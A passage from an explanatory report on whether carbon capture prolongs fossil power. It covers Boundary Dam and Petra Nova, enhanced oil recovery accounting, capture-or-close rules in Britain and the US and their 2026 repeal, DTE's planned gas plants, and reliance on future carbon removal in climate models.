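At the design rate, the retrofit would have cut emissions by more than half despite the long extension. If every year matched 2024, it would roughly break even. At the average rate so far, it would raise the total by about 6 million tonnes. The 59% average is probably a little low, because the unit does not run all year and so produces less CO2 than the design implies. SaskPower's emission figures allow a rough check. SaskPower reported that the unit emitted 376 tonnes per gigawatt-hour in the first quarter of 2025, when the capture plant was available 98.4% of the time. If the unit was running at its full 115 megawatts, it captured about 71% of its CO2, which is below the 76% needed to break even, even in a good quarter.

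All of this assumes that something clean would have replaced the unit, but SaskPower's alternative was gas. If a gas plant with 40% of the old unit's emissions had taken over at the end of 2021, total emissions over 30 years would have been about 18 million tonnes, and the refitted unit would have emitted less than that even at its average capture rate. The actual margin is smaller, because the refitted unit supplies less electricity than the old one and a gas plant sized to match it would burn less. Boundary Dam's climate benefit therefore depends heavily on whether it took the place of a gas plant or a wind farm. Neither calculation counts the oil that its CO2 helped to produce.

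### Coal as a bridge to nuclear power

Saskatchewan has since decided to keep its other coal units too, without first fitting them with capture. Closing them had been part of SaskPower's plan to halve its emissions by 2030 from 2005 levels. In June 2025 Jeremy Harrison, then the minister responsible for SaskPower, wrote to its employees that the company would extend the life of about 1,500 megawatts of coal capacity. SaskPower's *Coal* (2026) presents this as a bridge to nuclear power. The programme covers all seven remaining units, including Units 4 and 5, which SaskPower had put on standby instead of dismantling. They were due to close by the end of the 2020s and could now run to 2050.

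Harrison argued that the plan would protect jobs, meet growing demand and keep power affordable and reliable. The opposition New Democrats, citing a SaskPower submission to the province's rate review panel, say the estimated cost has risen by C$700 million from an initial C$900 million. Harrison replied that extending coal is cheaper. But Dolter (2026) estimated in *The High Cost of Coal-Fired Power as a Bridge to Nuclear* that the plan would cost customers more than a mix of gas and renewables and add 116 to 119 million tonnes of emissions between 2030 and 2050, about fifteen times what Boundary Dam's capture plant had caught by mid-2026. Environmentalists challenged the decision in court and lost (CBC News, *Court strikes down challenge of Sask.'s decision to extend life*, 2026).

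Capture plays a small part in this policy. Harrison wrote that the province would explore whether adding more capture units was viable, without committing to build them. SaskPower intends to coordinate Unit 3's next life extension with investment in capture, but it has yet to complete a refurbishment plan. The government's stated reasons for the policy were jobs, cost and reliability, which would apply equally without capture at Boundary Dam, though having one working capture plant may have made coal more respectable in Saskatchewan.

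### Petra Nova

Petra Nova's owners, the US power company NRG Energy and the Japanese oil company JX Nippon, built the plant at NRG's W.A. Parish station for about $1 billion, including $195 million from the Energy Department. It treated a stream of exhaust from Unit 8, one of four coal units there, equivalent to 240 megawatts of generation. The original plan was for 60 megawatts, but modelling indicated that this would capture too little CO2 to push a meaningful amount of oil out of any field, so the owners made the capture plant four times as large.

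The headline rate of 92.4% is the share of CO2 removed from that partial stream. Hart Energy gives the design target as 33% of the unit's emissions. The Energy and Policy Institute calculated that in 2017 the project captured 1.07 million tonnes, or 7% of the 15.3 million tonnes that the whole station emitted.

Petra Nova captured 72% of the planned amount in 2017, 81% in 2018 and 95% in 2019, reaching a total of 3.54 million tonnes by the end of 2019. Over the three years, full and partial outages totalled 367 days, about a third of the time. The capture plant caused 28% of the lost time, the gas plant 24% and Unit 8 16%. Hurricane Harvey also disrupted the oil field.

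The partners put the plant into reserve shutdown in May 2020, after the pandemic had lowered oil prices. The project's continuing income depended on selling oil. A slide in a presentation hosted by the United States Energy Association described Petra Nova as an oil company rather than a capture project, and noted that it had not received the federal tax credit for stored CO2. NRG mothballed the gas plant in 2021. In September 2022 it sold its half of the project to JX Nippon for $3.6 million, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *JX Nippon restarts Petra Nova carbon capture plant in Texas* (2023). That was less than 1% of half the original investment.

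Petra Nova's owners stopped capturing carbon when they lost income from oil, much as Grubert and Sawyer assumed other owners would when their tax credits ran out. Unit 8 did not have to stop, because the project had designed it to run independently of the capture plant. A fire at Unit 8 in 2022 delayed the restart. JX Nippon reopened the capture plant on 5 September 2023, after the unit was repaired and oil prices recovered. The company, now called ENEOS Xplora, still owns the project, and the University of Edinburgh's *Petra Nova Carbon Capture Project Details* lists it as operational.

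It is less clear that capture prolonged the life of Unit 8. The National Energy Technology Laboratory listed "a path forward for existing coal-fired power plants to continue producing energy" among the project's benefits, but that describes a purpose, not a postponed closure. The project's final report does describe a small effect on operation. NRG would normally turn Unit 8 down at night, when electricity was cheap. But the capture plant needed a steady supply of CO2-rich exhaust, so the project set a higher minimum output for the coal unit. When power prices did not cover Unit 8's running costs, this minimum gave NRG a reason to burn coal it would otherwise have left unburned.

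### What the extra oil does to the account

Petra Nova's CO2 travelled 81 miles by pipeline to the West Ranch field for enhanced oil recovery. Some of it came back up with the oil, and the field's operator separated and reinjected it. Researchers from the University of Texas estimated that 99.08% of the captured CO2 stayed underground and that most of the loss came from maintenance of surface equipment.

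By the end of 2019, enhanced recovery at West Ranch had yielded about 4.2 million barrels of oil and stored roughly 3.5 million tonnes of CO2, or about 0.84 tonnes for each extra barrel. A barrel of crude oil weighs around 0.136 tonnes and is about 85% carbon. Each tonne of carbon forms 3.67 tonnes of CO2 when it burns, so burning a barrel releases about 0.42 tonnes. The project therefore stored about twice as much CO2 as its oil released.

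Whether to count the 0.42 tonnes depends on the oil market. An extra barrel from Texas slightly lowers the price of oil, so other producers pump a little less, and drivers and factories burn a little more. If the barrel fully displaces another, total oil use does not change and the project keeps credit for everything it stored. If it displaces nothing, all of the CO2 from burning it counts against the project. The actual effect is somewhere between these two cases. The table works through the choice for West Ranch and for an invented field that stores only 0.30 tonnes per barrel.

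| Share of each barrel that adds to total oil use | Net saving per barrel, West Ranch | Net saving per barrel, invented field |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 tonnes | 0.30 tonnes |
| Half | 0.63 tonnes | 0.09 tonnes |
| All | 0.42 tonnes | −0.12 tonnes |

Displacement affects only the size of the saving at West Ranch, but in the invented field it determines whether there is any saving. A real field can move from the West Ranch column towards the invented one as it ages, because operators need a lot of new CO2 to fill the rock at the start and can later rely more on recycled CO2. The figure of 0.84 comes from the first three years, so it probably overstates the project's lifetime average. Charging all the gas plant's emissions to the project would take off another 0.22 tonnes per barrel, leaving a saving of between 0.20 and 0.62 before counting the energy used to refine the oil.

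The table also assumes that Unit 8 would have burned the same amount of coal without the project. If capture made it burn more coal, the credit shrinks. The same caution applies to Boundary Dam, which sends most of its CO2 to an oil field and the rest into a deep saltwater formation at the Aquistore site.

### The operators' case

Operators and their supporters point out that these were the first plants of their kind and that both improved. Boundary Dam's equipment, which worked badly in 2015, was available 99.3% of the time in the last quarter of 2025. The Clean Air Task Force (2020), an environmental group that supports carbon capture, stressed that Petra Nova was built on time and within budget. It also argued that the gas plant's poor reliability might be peculiar to Petra Nova, whose owners had bought the turbine second-hand. Gas plants are usually dependable. If so, a forecast for the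 next project could leave out close to a quarter of Petra Nova's lost time.

IEEFA draws the opposite lesson, that similar breakdowns would affect any capture project, especially at an ageing coal plant. It lists the CO2 pipeline among the sources of trouble, although the pipeline caused less than 1% of Petra Nova's lost time. Its broader point is stronger, because a capture project depends on the coal unit and the capture plant running while the buyer is taking the CO2. Petra Nova's operators conceded that they had underestimated how hard it would be to run at 85% of capacity over a year.

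Part of SaskPower's case is that it wanted steady power from local fuel, and capture let it have that with emissions comparable to a new gas plant's. The company compared the project with gas, and the calculation above suggests that this was reasonable. Critics object that wind and solar power were alternatives too. SaskPower was already expanding wind power but saw coal as the steady supply that had to run alongside it.

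The supporters' remaining argument is that others can learn from the plants' mistakes. The Knowledge Centre advises on capture at cement works and steel plants, which have fewer alternatives to it than electricity generation does, and it supported 11 industrial design studies in Alberta. If those studies lead to working plants, Boundary Dam will have contributed more than the carbon dioxide it captured itself. In coal power, the lessons have spread slowly. NRG Energy's *Petra Nova Carbon Capture Facility* describes the project as one of only three utility-scale capture facilities on a power plant in the world.

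## Rules that told power plants to capture or close

Rules like Canada's set a deadline after which an owner can keep a plant open only by capturing its carbon. They address the usual complaint about carbon capture, which is that an owner can keep a plant open by promising capture without building anything. Canada's rule led SaskPower to refit one coal unit at Boundary Dam and retire two others. Britain adopted a rule of this kind for new coal plants in 2009, and the United States adopted a broader one in 2024, but nobody has built a capture plant to comply with either.

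### Britain's coal rule and "capture-ready" plants

In April 2009 Ed Miliband, then Britain's energy secretary, announced that anyone building a coal plant in England or Wales would have to fit capture to at least 300 megawatts of its output from the start. The owner would have to extend capture to the rest once the technology was proven, which the government expected by about 2020. The best-known proposal was the energy company E.ON's plan for a 1,600-megawatt coal plant at Kingsnorth in Kent. The rule would have covered roughly a fifth of its output, so the plant could still have emitted most of its CO2 for years.

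E.ON postponed Kingsnorth six months later, blaming weak electricity demand in the recession, and never built it. Developers dropped a similar plant at Hunterston in Scotland in 2012. The government had intended to subsidise the early capture equipment, but it cancelled one funding competition in 2011 and another, worth £1 billion, in 2015. No new coal plant opened, and Britain's last coal plant closed in September 2024. The rule did not prolong coal power. It is harder to say whether the rule helped to end it, because the recession, the protests at Kingsnorth and the missing subsidies also discouraged new coal plants.

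For other large plants, including gas plants, the government required much less. Under guidance from November 2009, anyone proposing a plant of 300 megawatts or more had to show that it was "capture-ready". This meant reserving land for the equipment, showing that a retrofit was technically feasible, identifying a storage area and a route to it, and arguing that capture could become economic during the plant's life. The guidance set no deadline for fitting capture. Reserving land has some value, since a plant hemmed in by other buildings may be impossible to retrofit. But companies have kept opening large gas plants in Britain, and none has yet fitted capture at commercial scale.

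### The American rule of 2024

The US Supreme Court had limited what the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could require before it wrote its rule. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the court held that EPA could not base emission limits on shifting generation from fossil fuels to cleaner sources, as Mondaq's *Power Plants See Fewer Emissions Regulations As EPA Repeals Greenhouse Gas Limits* explains. EPA therefore could not set a limit by assuming that a utility would replace a coal plant with a wind farm. It had to base the limit on something the owner could do at the plant itself, which left add-on fixes as the way to get deep cuts at a coal plant.

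EPA issued its Carbon Pollution Standards in April 2024. The requirements for an existing coal unit depended on how long its owner planned to keep it open.

| Owner's commitment | Basis of the limit | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Close before 2032 | No limit | None |
| Close before 2039 | Burning 40% natural gas with the coal | 1 January 2030 |
| Run in 2039 or later | Capturing 90% of the CO2 | 1 January 2032 |

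The exemption in the top row let owners of the oldest units comply easily, without new equipment, by committing to a closing date. The capture requirement was a yearly limit on CO2 per unit of electricity, set 88.4% below the generating unit's previous rate. Owners could meet the limit by any method, but in practice a plant that kept burning coal could meet it only with capture.

From January 2032, new gas turbines running at more than 40% of their capacity over the year also had to meet a limit based on 90% capture. New turbines that ran less faced much weaker limits. EPA left existing gas turbines for a later rule, which it never issued.

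Grubert and Sawyer worried that owners would switch off their capture units when the 45Q tax credits ran out. The rule would have addressed this by making it illegal for a coal unit to go back to emitting freely.

### Whether capture was "adequately demonstrated"

The Clean Air Act requires EPA to base such limits on a system of emission reduction that it finds "adequately demonstrated", taking cost into account. EPA cited Boundary Dam, Petra Nova, and smaller capture units at coal plants in Maryland and Oklahoma. It argued that the law lets it project from existing technology to what owners could build by the deadline. It also counted the 45Q credit in judging the cost reasonable.

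The power industry objected that capture would be prohibitively expensive and that the technology was not feasible, leaving owners no choice but to retire the coal fleet, according to WKMS's *As coal declines in KY and across US, Trump's EPA drops CO2*. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, also doubted that companies could get permits and financing for the pipelines and storage sites and build them by 2032.

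The operating record supports the industry's complaint about the 90% figure. Petra Nova treated only part of one unit's exhaust, and Boundary Dam, which treats a whole unit's, captured an estimated 76% in its best calendar year. The EPA could reply that Boundary Dam's owner, SaskPower, never had to capture more. Canada's limit was 420 tonnes of CO2 per gigawatt-hour, roughly what a gas plant emits, and Boundary Dam met it comfortably in early 2025. A strict yearly limit would have given SaskPower a reason to reduce the coal unit's output whenever the capture plant failed. The EPA's target is therefore more plausible than the Canadian results suggest, but no coal plant had met it for a full year.

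Cost was a weaker objection for some owners than for others. A unit with a storage site nearby and many years left might recover its costs through the tax credit. A small, old unit far from any storage site was unlikely to, but its owner could use the exemption for early closure.

In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington and then the Supreme Court refused to suspend the rule while opponents challenged it. In January 2025, days before Donald Trump returned to office, EPA turned down requests to reconsider it, according to the Federal Register (2025).

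### The repeal of September 2026

Trump's EPA announced a partial repeal on 14 September 2026, effective 16 November. According to National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026), the agency now found that 90% capture was not adequately demonstrated and cost too much, and that the necessary infrastructure was unlikely to be ready by 2032. It also called burning gas in coal boilers inefficient and doubted that the pipelines for it would exist by 2030.

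EPA also argued that an impracticable capture requirement would force plants to retire, which would amount to the generation shifting that the Supreme Court had ruled out. If courts accept this, regulators could require deep cuts only where an add-on fix is practical. Coal plants that can't be cleaned up affordably would then be safer from regulation than those that can.

In June 2025 EPA had proposed to repeal all greenhouse gas limits on power plants, on the ground that American plants do not contribute significantly to dangerous air pollution. But it finalised the narrower version, which rests mostly on technical findings. Courts still give agencies some leeway on such findings, but since a 2024 Supreme Court decision they no longer defer to an agency's reading of the law. A later administration could reverse the technical findings with a new record. In a supplemental proposal, EPA has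 meanwhile argued that the Clean Air Act does not authorise limits on power plants' greenhouse gases at all. National Law Review notes that a court ruling upholding that argument would be much harder to undo.

Limits from 2015 remain in force for now, including one that requires new coal plants to capture some of their carbon dioxide. They would apply to the plants that developers have proposed in West Virginia and Alaska. If EPA finalizes the supplemental proposal, no federal limit will require the developers to install the capture equipment they have promised.

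EPA said in June 2025 that its proposed repeal would save the power sector $19 billion in regulatory costs over two decades. According to Mondaq, the agency put the "social cost savings" of the final repeal at $310 billion. The two figures evidently measure different things, and it would be misleading to present the larger one as money that utilities would have spent on capture.

Health and environmental groups, including the American Lung Association, sued within hours of the rule's publication on 17 September. They say EPA cannot repeal the standards without replacing them. Jones (2026) reported in *Power Plant Emissions Repeal Faces States* that states, the District of Columbia and several cities filed their own challenge on 1 October, and that the court had not ruled on the merits by 3 November.

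The repeal may do little to help coal. The Energy Department forecast that coal generation would fall by 8% in 2026 and another 6% in 2027, WKMS reported. In CBS News' *Michigan experts concerned about EPA repeal of Biden-era pollution regulations*, Michael Craig of the University of Michigan said that market forces would keep pushing coal plants out, and that he worried more about new gas plants. Without a requirement to capture carbon, he said, industry loses a signal to scale up a technology it will need in the long run.

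### Coal plants under emergency orders

While EPA was repealing the rule, the Energy Department was ordering some coal plants to stay open, and none of them had to capture their CO2. The department used section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the energy secretary make plants run in an emergency. Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026), a law firm's analysis, counts more than 40 such orders and extensions since May 2025.

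A planned closing date does not guarantee that a power plant will close. Consumers Energy had planned to shut its 64-year-old J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan in May 2025 and had arranged replacement power. Days before, the Energy Department ordered the plant to stay open, citing the threat of outages and the needs of data centres. Keeping it running has cost $259 million, which Consumers wants to recover from customers in eleven states, according to Grist's *A federal judge just told Trump there's no 'emergency'*.

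On 11 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the Campbell order. Judge Cornelia Pillard called the emergency power "essentially a narrow, last-resort backstop". The ruling did not immediately close the plant, and the government could still ask for a rehearing or go to the Supreme Court. The Daily Beast's *Court Deals Trump Humiliating Blow Over ‘Energy Emergency’* reported that challenges to other orders were pending.

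The orders probably affected emissions sooner than the repeal could. Owners retired only 4.6 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, the least since 2008 and under half of what they had scheduled, according to Reuters' *US power plants may avert retirement in 2026, EIA says* (2026). Rising demand and high prices also gave owners reasons to delay. An order like the one for Campbell is the worst case on the break-even test, because the plant runs for extra years and captures nothing.

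### DTE's gas plants in Michigan

DTE Energy, which supplies electricity to 2.3 million customers in south-east Michigan, still plans to leave coal. It agreed in 2023 to retire two units of its Monroe coal plant by the end of 2028 and the other two by the end of 2032, in a settlement that the Michigan Public Service Commission (2023) approved. On 24 September 2026 it filed a 20-year plan with the same commission that includes two new gas plants. The 1,400-megawatt plant would cost $3.9 billion and open by the end of 2031, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *DTE Names Sites, Costs for 2 Gas Plants* (2026). The 700-megawatt plant would open in Milan Township in late 2032 and run for at least 30 years, according to CBS News' *DTE considering site between Milan, Dundee for gas-fired electric power plant*.

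Michigan law requires utilities to supply 80% clean electricity by 2035 and 100% by 2040. Wind, solar and nuclear power count as clean, but a gas plant counts only if it captures and permanently stores at least 90% of its CO2. Gas plants that open in 2031 and 2032 therefore have about eight years before they would need to capture their CO2 or be replaced. DTE says capture will help it reach the state's goals, according to Canary Media's *A Michigan utility’s iffy plan to trap CO2*. In its public summary, *Building the Energy Grid of the Future*, DTE lists more gas capacity and promises to meet the clean energy requirements but does not mention capture.

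DTE defends the plants as a replacement for Monroe's 3 gigawatts. The rest of its plan includes 15 gigawatts of renewable power and 4.5 gigawatts of storage, and the company says the whole plan would cost $3.5 billion less than its 2022 version. Gas plants would emit much less than Monroe does. Environmental groups contend that the 2.1 gigawatts of gas would mainly serve 2.4 gigawatts of data centre demand (Allnutt, *How data centers factor into DTE's 20-year power plan*, 2026). The Sierra Club wants the commission to make DTE model its needs with and without data centres (WKAR, *DTE's proposed long term plan has hidden risks due to data centers*, 2026). That would supply a comparison usually missing from arguments about whether a fix prolonged the problem.

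If DTE never builds capture, the main constraint is the state's clean energy standard, which applies to the company's whole electricity supply and so does not require capture on either plant. DTE would have to stop using the plants to supply its customers, replace their output with clean power, or persuade the state to relax the deadline. The commission can grant extensions for good cause, and legislators can amend the law.

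Shannon Fisk, a lawyer at the environmental law group Earthjustice, thought it "wildly imprudent" to build a gas plant and only then work out how to comply. A plant without capture might run for just a few years before the standards made it unprofitable, he told Planet Detroit (2025). But a regulated utility shares that risk with its customers, who may go on paying for the plant after it closes if the commission approves the cost. That gives the commission a reason to let the plant run.

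Something similar has already happened in Michigan's Upper Peninsula, where a utility built gas plants to replace coal a few years before the state passed its 2040 target. Regulators must now decide what to do with the plants, and are considering capture among other options. The company says the plants are critical because the area has few transmission lines, according to The Daily Climate's *Michigan's clean energy push faces challenges from natural gas plants*. A region comes to depend on a plant more each year it runs.

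### What a deadline does to an owner's plans

DTE's smaller plant can show what difference it makes whether carbon capture is promised or required. This example assumes that the plant opens in late 2032, runs steadily for 30 years and emits one unit of CO2 a year without capture. It also assumes that capture, if the owner builds it, removes the full 90%.

| Outcome | Emissions over 30 years |
|---|---|
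| Capture from opening, as the 2024 federal rule would have required | 3 units |
| Closure at the start of 2040 | About 7 units |
| Capture from 2040, to meet Michigan's standard | About 9 units |
| State relaxes the standard and DTE never builds capture | 30 units |

The figures leave out methane leaks and whatever the plant displaces, and DTE could have avoided the federal requirement by running the turbines less. Still, most of the difference comes from whether the 2040 standard holds. DTE would have had to account for the cost of capture before deciding to build under the federal rule, but its present plan allows it to build the plants first and face that cost years later.

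An obligation also changes what companies have reason to say about capture. When the power industry faced a federal deadline, it stressed that the technology was unproven and expensive, but a utility that wants permission for a gas plant has good reason to stress the technology's promise. Both positions can be true, since the federal deadline was 2032 and DTE is talking about 2040, and the technology might improve enough in those eight years. But it will probably improve less if nobody has to buy the equipment in the meantime.

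An obligation only works if owners expect it to last. The American rule set its first deadline almost six years ahead, with a presidential election in between, so an owner could sensibly wait and sue rather than order equipment. The government repealed the rule less than two and a half years after issuing it. Monroe's closing dates have held so far because DTE still wants to stop burning coal and no emergency order has prevented it. The commission could seek a similar commitment for the gas plants by making DTE agree, before it starts building, to capture their carbon or close them by 2040.

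## Future carbon removal in climate models

DTE's plan would let the company build gas plants now and deal with their CO2 in 2040. Many climate scenarios apply the same reasoning to the whole world, with emissions falling fairly slowly at first and people removing the excess CO2 from the air later in the century. The scenarios come from integrated assessment models, computer models used to find low-cost energy and emission paths to a climate target. Governments consult these scenarios when they decide how fast to act, so critics worry that including removal nobody has built yet makes slow cuts look adequate.

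### Why the cheapest path removes carbon late

Because warming depends on total emissions, modellers can turn a temperature target into a carbon budget, the amount the world can still emit before it passes the target. The model then searches for the cheapest way to stay within that budget by 2100. Every tonne emitted uses up part of the budget for good unless the model includes carbon removal, which lets the world emit a tonne in 2025, take it back in 2075, and end up with the same total as if it had never emitted it.

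The discount rate largely determines which of these is cheaper. It is the yearly rate at which the model shrinks future costs when comparing them with present ones. Economists justify it on the grounds that money invested today will grow and that people will probably be richer later. At a discount rate r, a cost of C dollars paid in t years counts as

C / (1 + r)^t

If removing a tonne of CO2 will cost $200 in 50 years, that counts as $122 today at a discount rate of 1%, $46 at 3% and $17 at 5%. At the 5% rate, the model would use the later removal instead of any cut today that costs more than $17 a tonne, although the people who do the removing will pay the full $200. Modellers usually limit how much removal can happen in a year, so some more expensive early cuts remain in the result.

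Two assumptions make relying on future removal look safer than it is. The usual calculation treats removal as certain to be available at the stated price, which no government can count on. It also often applies the climate target only to 2100, which allows overshoot, meaning that the world passes a temperature limit or carbon budget for a time and removes the excess later. If only the final temperature counts, the model assigns no cost to the extra heat people live through during the overshoot.

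Grant, Hawkes and colleagues (2021), in *Confronting mitigation deterrence in low-carbon scenarios*, distinguish this delay from substitution between industries, in which an airline, for example, keeps emitting while somebody else removes an equal amount of CO2 in the same year. The two often go together. McLaren (2020), in *Quantifying the potential scale of mitigation deterrence from greenhouse gas removal techniques*, cites a 2017 study of the EU's earlier target, an 80% cut from 1990 levels by 2050. When the researchers added bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) to the available options, it removed about 0.8 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. Buildings then had to cut their emissions by only 36% instead of 87%, and industry by 65% instead of 78%. Almost 90% of the CO2 that BECCS removed replaced cuts elsewhere.

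If BECCS then failed, the EU could not quickly switch to the other path, because cutting emissions from buildings by 87% takes decades of stricter standards for new houses and faster refurbishment of old ones. A country that had built for the easier target would be left with houses that emit too much to meet the harder one.

### How BECCS entered the scenarios

According to Grant and colleagues, early work treated removal largely as a way to manage risk, held in reserve in case the climate proved more sensitive than expected. Most later scenarios used it to reach a fixed target more cheaply. BECCS fits that purpose well because a BECCS plant sells energy while it removes CO2, and modellers knew its parts (crops, power stations and capture units) well enough to estimate a price. McLaren describes BECCS as a placeholder for all kinds of removal in models that had few other options.

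The IPCC's 2014 assessment included 116 scenarios with a high probability of staying below 2°C. Of these, 104 used BECCS, most on a large scale, and the median in 2100 was about 160 exajoules of bioenergy a year, around a quarter of the primary energy the world uses today. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions, confirmed in comments published by the website Skeptical Science that the assessment's negative emissions came mostly from BECCS, while a handful of scenarios also planted forests. On the same page, Sami Yassa of the Natural Resources Defense Council disputed that BECCS would remove any carbon after accounting for its direct and indirect emissions.

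In 2014, *Betting on negative emissions*, by Fuss, Canadell and colleagues, warned that bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) was unproven and that its wide use in scenarios "might become a dangerous distraction". A summary published the same year by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, *Be careful when betting on negative emissions*, concluded that the 2°C target might be harder to reach than people had thought, because it would require industrial use of a still largely unexplored technology.

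In *The trouble with negative emissions* (2016), Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters doubted that anyone could deliver carbon removal on the scale in the models, and they objected on ethical grounds to betting on it. The philosopher Henry Shue has made a related argument that if the bet failed, the people who put off the emissions cuts would mostly be dead, and the harm would fall on later generations, especially the poorest.

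Modellers have since added other methods, but almost all scenarios still include BECCS. *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, a regular assessment by an international group of researchers, compares the scenarios used in its editions (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026). In the first edition, 96% of 540 scenarios included BECCS and 27% included direct air capture. All 24 global scenarios in the 2026 edition include BECCS, and 23 include direct air capture.

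### The same target with and without removal

Grant and colleagues ran TIAM-Grantham, a model of the world's energy system, with and without carbon removal to measure how much removal changes the near-term path. Both sets of runs had a budget of 800 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2018 and 2100, which gives a 66% chance of keeping warming in 2100 to about 1.75°C. In the runs with removal, the model could use BECCS, direct air capture and new forests, and it could temporarily exceed the budget. The researchers did not test a 1.5°C target because it is very hard to reach without at least a little removal.

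| Discount rate | CO2 emissions in 2030 with removal | CO2 emissions in 2030 without removal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.1 billion tonnes | 10.7 billion tonnes | 9.4 billion tonnes |
| 3% | 24.2 billion tonnes | 11.4 billion tonnes | 12.8 billion tonnes |
| 5% | 28.6 billion tonnes | 12.1 billion tonnes | 16.5 billion tonnes |

At a 5% discount rate, the prospect of later removal allows the world to aim for the same temperature while emitting 16.5 billion tonnes more in 2030, which is more than a third of today's yearly emissions. Lowering the discount rate reduces the difference, but even at 1%, emissions in 2030 are nearly twice as high in runs with removal as in runs without it. The rate has little effect in the runs without removal, because a fixed carbon budget that can't be refilled leaves little choice about timing.

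At the 5% rate, emissions in the 2020s fall by 2.9% a year on the path with removal, and the world installs 330 gigawatts of renewable power annually. Without removal, emissions fall by 10.9% a year and annual installations reach 930 gigawatts. Fossil fuels supply 65% of final energy in 2030 on the first path and 37% on the second, a difference worth a great deal to companies with coal mines or gas fields.

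Future carbon removal also has value for everybody else. The path without it costs about 3% of global economic output on average over the century, compared with 1% for the path with it. Without removal, the cost peaks at 5–6% in the mid-2030s, and much of the early cut in emissions comes from people using less energy. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that such a fast change could hurt poorer households and regions, and doubt that it would be politically feasible. The path with removal spreads the effort out, with the highest costs after 2050.

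The world has followed neither path. Edwards and colleagues put gross CO2 emissions at about 44 billion tonnes a year, so they would have to fall by roughly a third by 2030 to reach even the higher figure of 28.6 billion. If governments had followed the scenarios with removal, they would have cut emissions much more than they did, so the models' reliance on removal can't be the main reason for the shortfall. It may have lowered the targets that governments then missed, or governments may be relying on future removal more loosely than any model does.

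### Planning for removal that may not arrive

The runs above assume that planners know from the start whether removal will work. Grant and colleagues then ran cases in which removal becomes available after 2030 with probability p or fails completely with probability 1 − p. The model sets emission cuts for the 2020s before the outcome is known, and it minimizes the expected cost across both outcomes. In some runs, the researchers also made the planner risk-averse by adding a penalty for uncertain costs.

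If carbon removal has only a 20% chance of failing, the cheapest strategy for 1.75°C cuts 2030 emissions to about 12 billion tonnes. That is 17 billion tonnes lower than if removal were certain, and practically the same as if removal were known to be impossible. The extra cut is smaller for a 2°C target. Across the study, it ranges from 3 to 17 billion tonnes.

A one-in-five risk has such a large effect because the model has to meet the target in every outcome. If planners cut slowly in the 2020s and removal then fails, the model cannot find any path that meets 1.75°C and still supplies enough energy, so it must avoid that situation however unlikely it is. At 2°C the carbon budget is larger and the target can still be met after removal fails, though at high cost, so a small risk has less influence. A government willing to accept some chance of missing its target would cut less in the 2020s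 than the 1.75°C result suggests. The result is still useful to a government that says it is committed to the target, because it shows how much that government would have to cut in the 2020s to meet the target even if removal fails.

Another limitation is that the study treats only carbon removal as uncertain, though technologies for clean steel, long-distance transport and backup for wind and solar power could also fall short. Grant and colleagues accept this, but reply that many ways of cutting emissions, such as renewable power and electric heating, already work. They think including the other uncertainties would strengthen the case for adopting these proven methods early.

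Another set of runs covers the rest of the century. The runs vary whether planners in the 2020s count on future carbon removal and whether that removal later works. The table gives the results for the 1.75°C target.

| Plans in the 2020s | What happens afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count on removal | It fails, but each decade planners expect it in the next | Emissions exceed the budget by more than 400 billion tonnes, and warming exceeds the target by about 0.3°C |
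| Count on removal | It fails, and planners try to make up for it with faster cuts | The model finds no way to meet the target |
| Do not count on removal | It works, and planners relax their cuts | The world meets the target, and fossil fuel use stays level for 40 years before declining |
| Do not count on removal | It works, and planners keep cutting anyway | Removal takes out an extra 825 billion tonnes, and warming in 2100 is about 1.2°C |

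Overall, the study finds that repeated failure leads to warming 0.2–0.3°C above target. This case assumes that planners never learn, which Grant and colleagues compare to the cycles of hype around other promised technologies that always seem to be ten years away. The case in which planners try to catch up after one lost decade is in some ways more worrying, because they do learn and still miss the 1.75°C target. They can still meet the 2°C target, but at a much higher cost.

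A fossil fuel company would benefit most if emissions cuts were relaxed once removal worked, because it could keep selling at a steady rate for decades while the world met its target. Continuing the cuts would cost only about 20% more in present value than the path without removal, and would leave the world much cooler. Grant and colleagues object that almost all modelled scenarios use removal only to allow more fossil fuel use, when it could also lower the final temperature or guard against the climate responding worse than expected. Separate targets for cuts and removal would make those uses easier to protect.

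### McLaren's worst case

A cost-minimising model counts each future tonne of removal once, but companies and governments may count it several times or fail to check whether it happened. McLaren estimated how much extra CO2 could reach the atmosphere between 2020 and 2100 if reliance on removal went wrong in several ways at once. He compared this with a world that aims to limit warming to 1.5°C and succeeds. His figures are in billions of tonnes of carbon (GtC), and one GtC equals 3.67 billion tonnes of CO2.

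**Substitution and failure.** Governments plan for removal in place of some emission cuts, and the removal never comes. McLaren began with the 71–281 GtC of removal that the IPCC found in scenarios for 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. He estimated that 70% of this removal replaced emission cuts, based partly on a comparison of earlier model runs with and without removal. The other 30% would have been additional to emission cuts, so its failure would not count as deterrence. Seventy per cent of the IPCC range is 50–197 GtC. A later comparison of models that included direct air capture had 164–327 GtC of removal, so he extended the range to 50–229 GtC, with 70% of 327 as the upper end. The 70% share is uncertain, and one of his methods gave a range of 35% to 84%.

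Removal projects can cause emissions of their own, known as rebounds. Farmers may clear land to grow energy crops or to replace the food crops they displace. McLaren put emissions from this clearing at up to 55 GtC and added 25–79 GtC for enhanced oil recovery, which gives 25–134 GtC in all. The oil estimate assumes that a field stores about 0.3 tonnes of CO2 per extra barrel. Petra Nova's field stored 0.84 tonnes per extra barrel in its first three years, and at that rate the oil would not add to emissions.

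**Mitigation foregone.** People may also skip emission cuts because they expect someone to remove the CO2 later, even though there is no plan for it. McLaren illustrates this with volunteers who plant trees that will take up 100 tonnes of carbon. The volunteers, the organisers, the landowner and a company that buys the carbon credits might each feel entitled to emit 100 tonnes, although at most one of them is right. He calls these imagined offsets.

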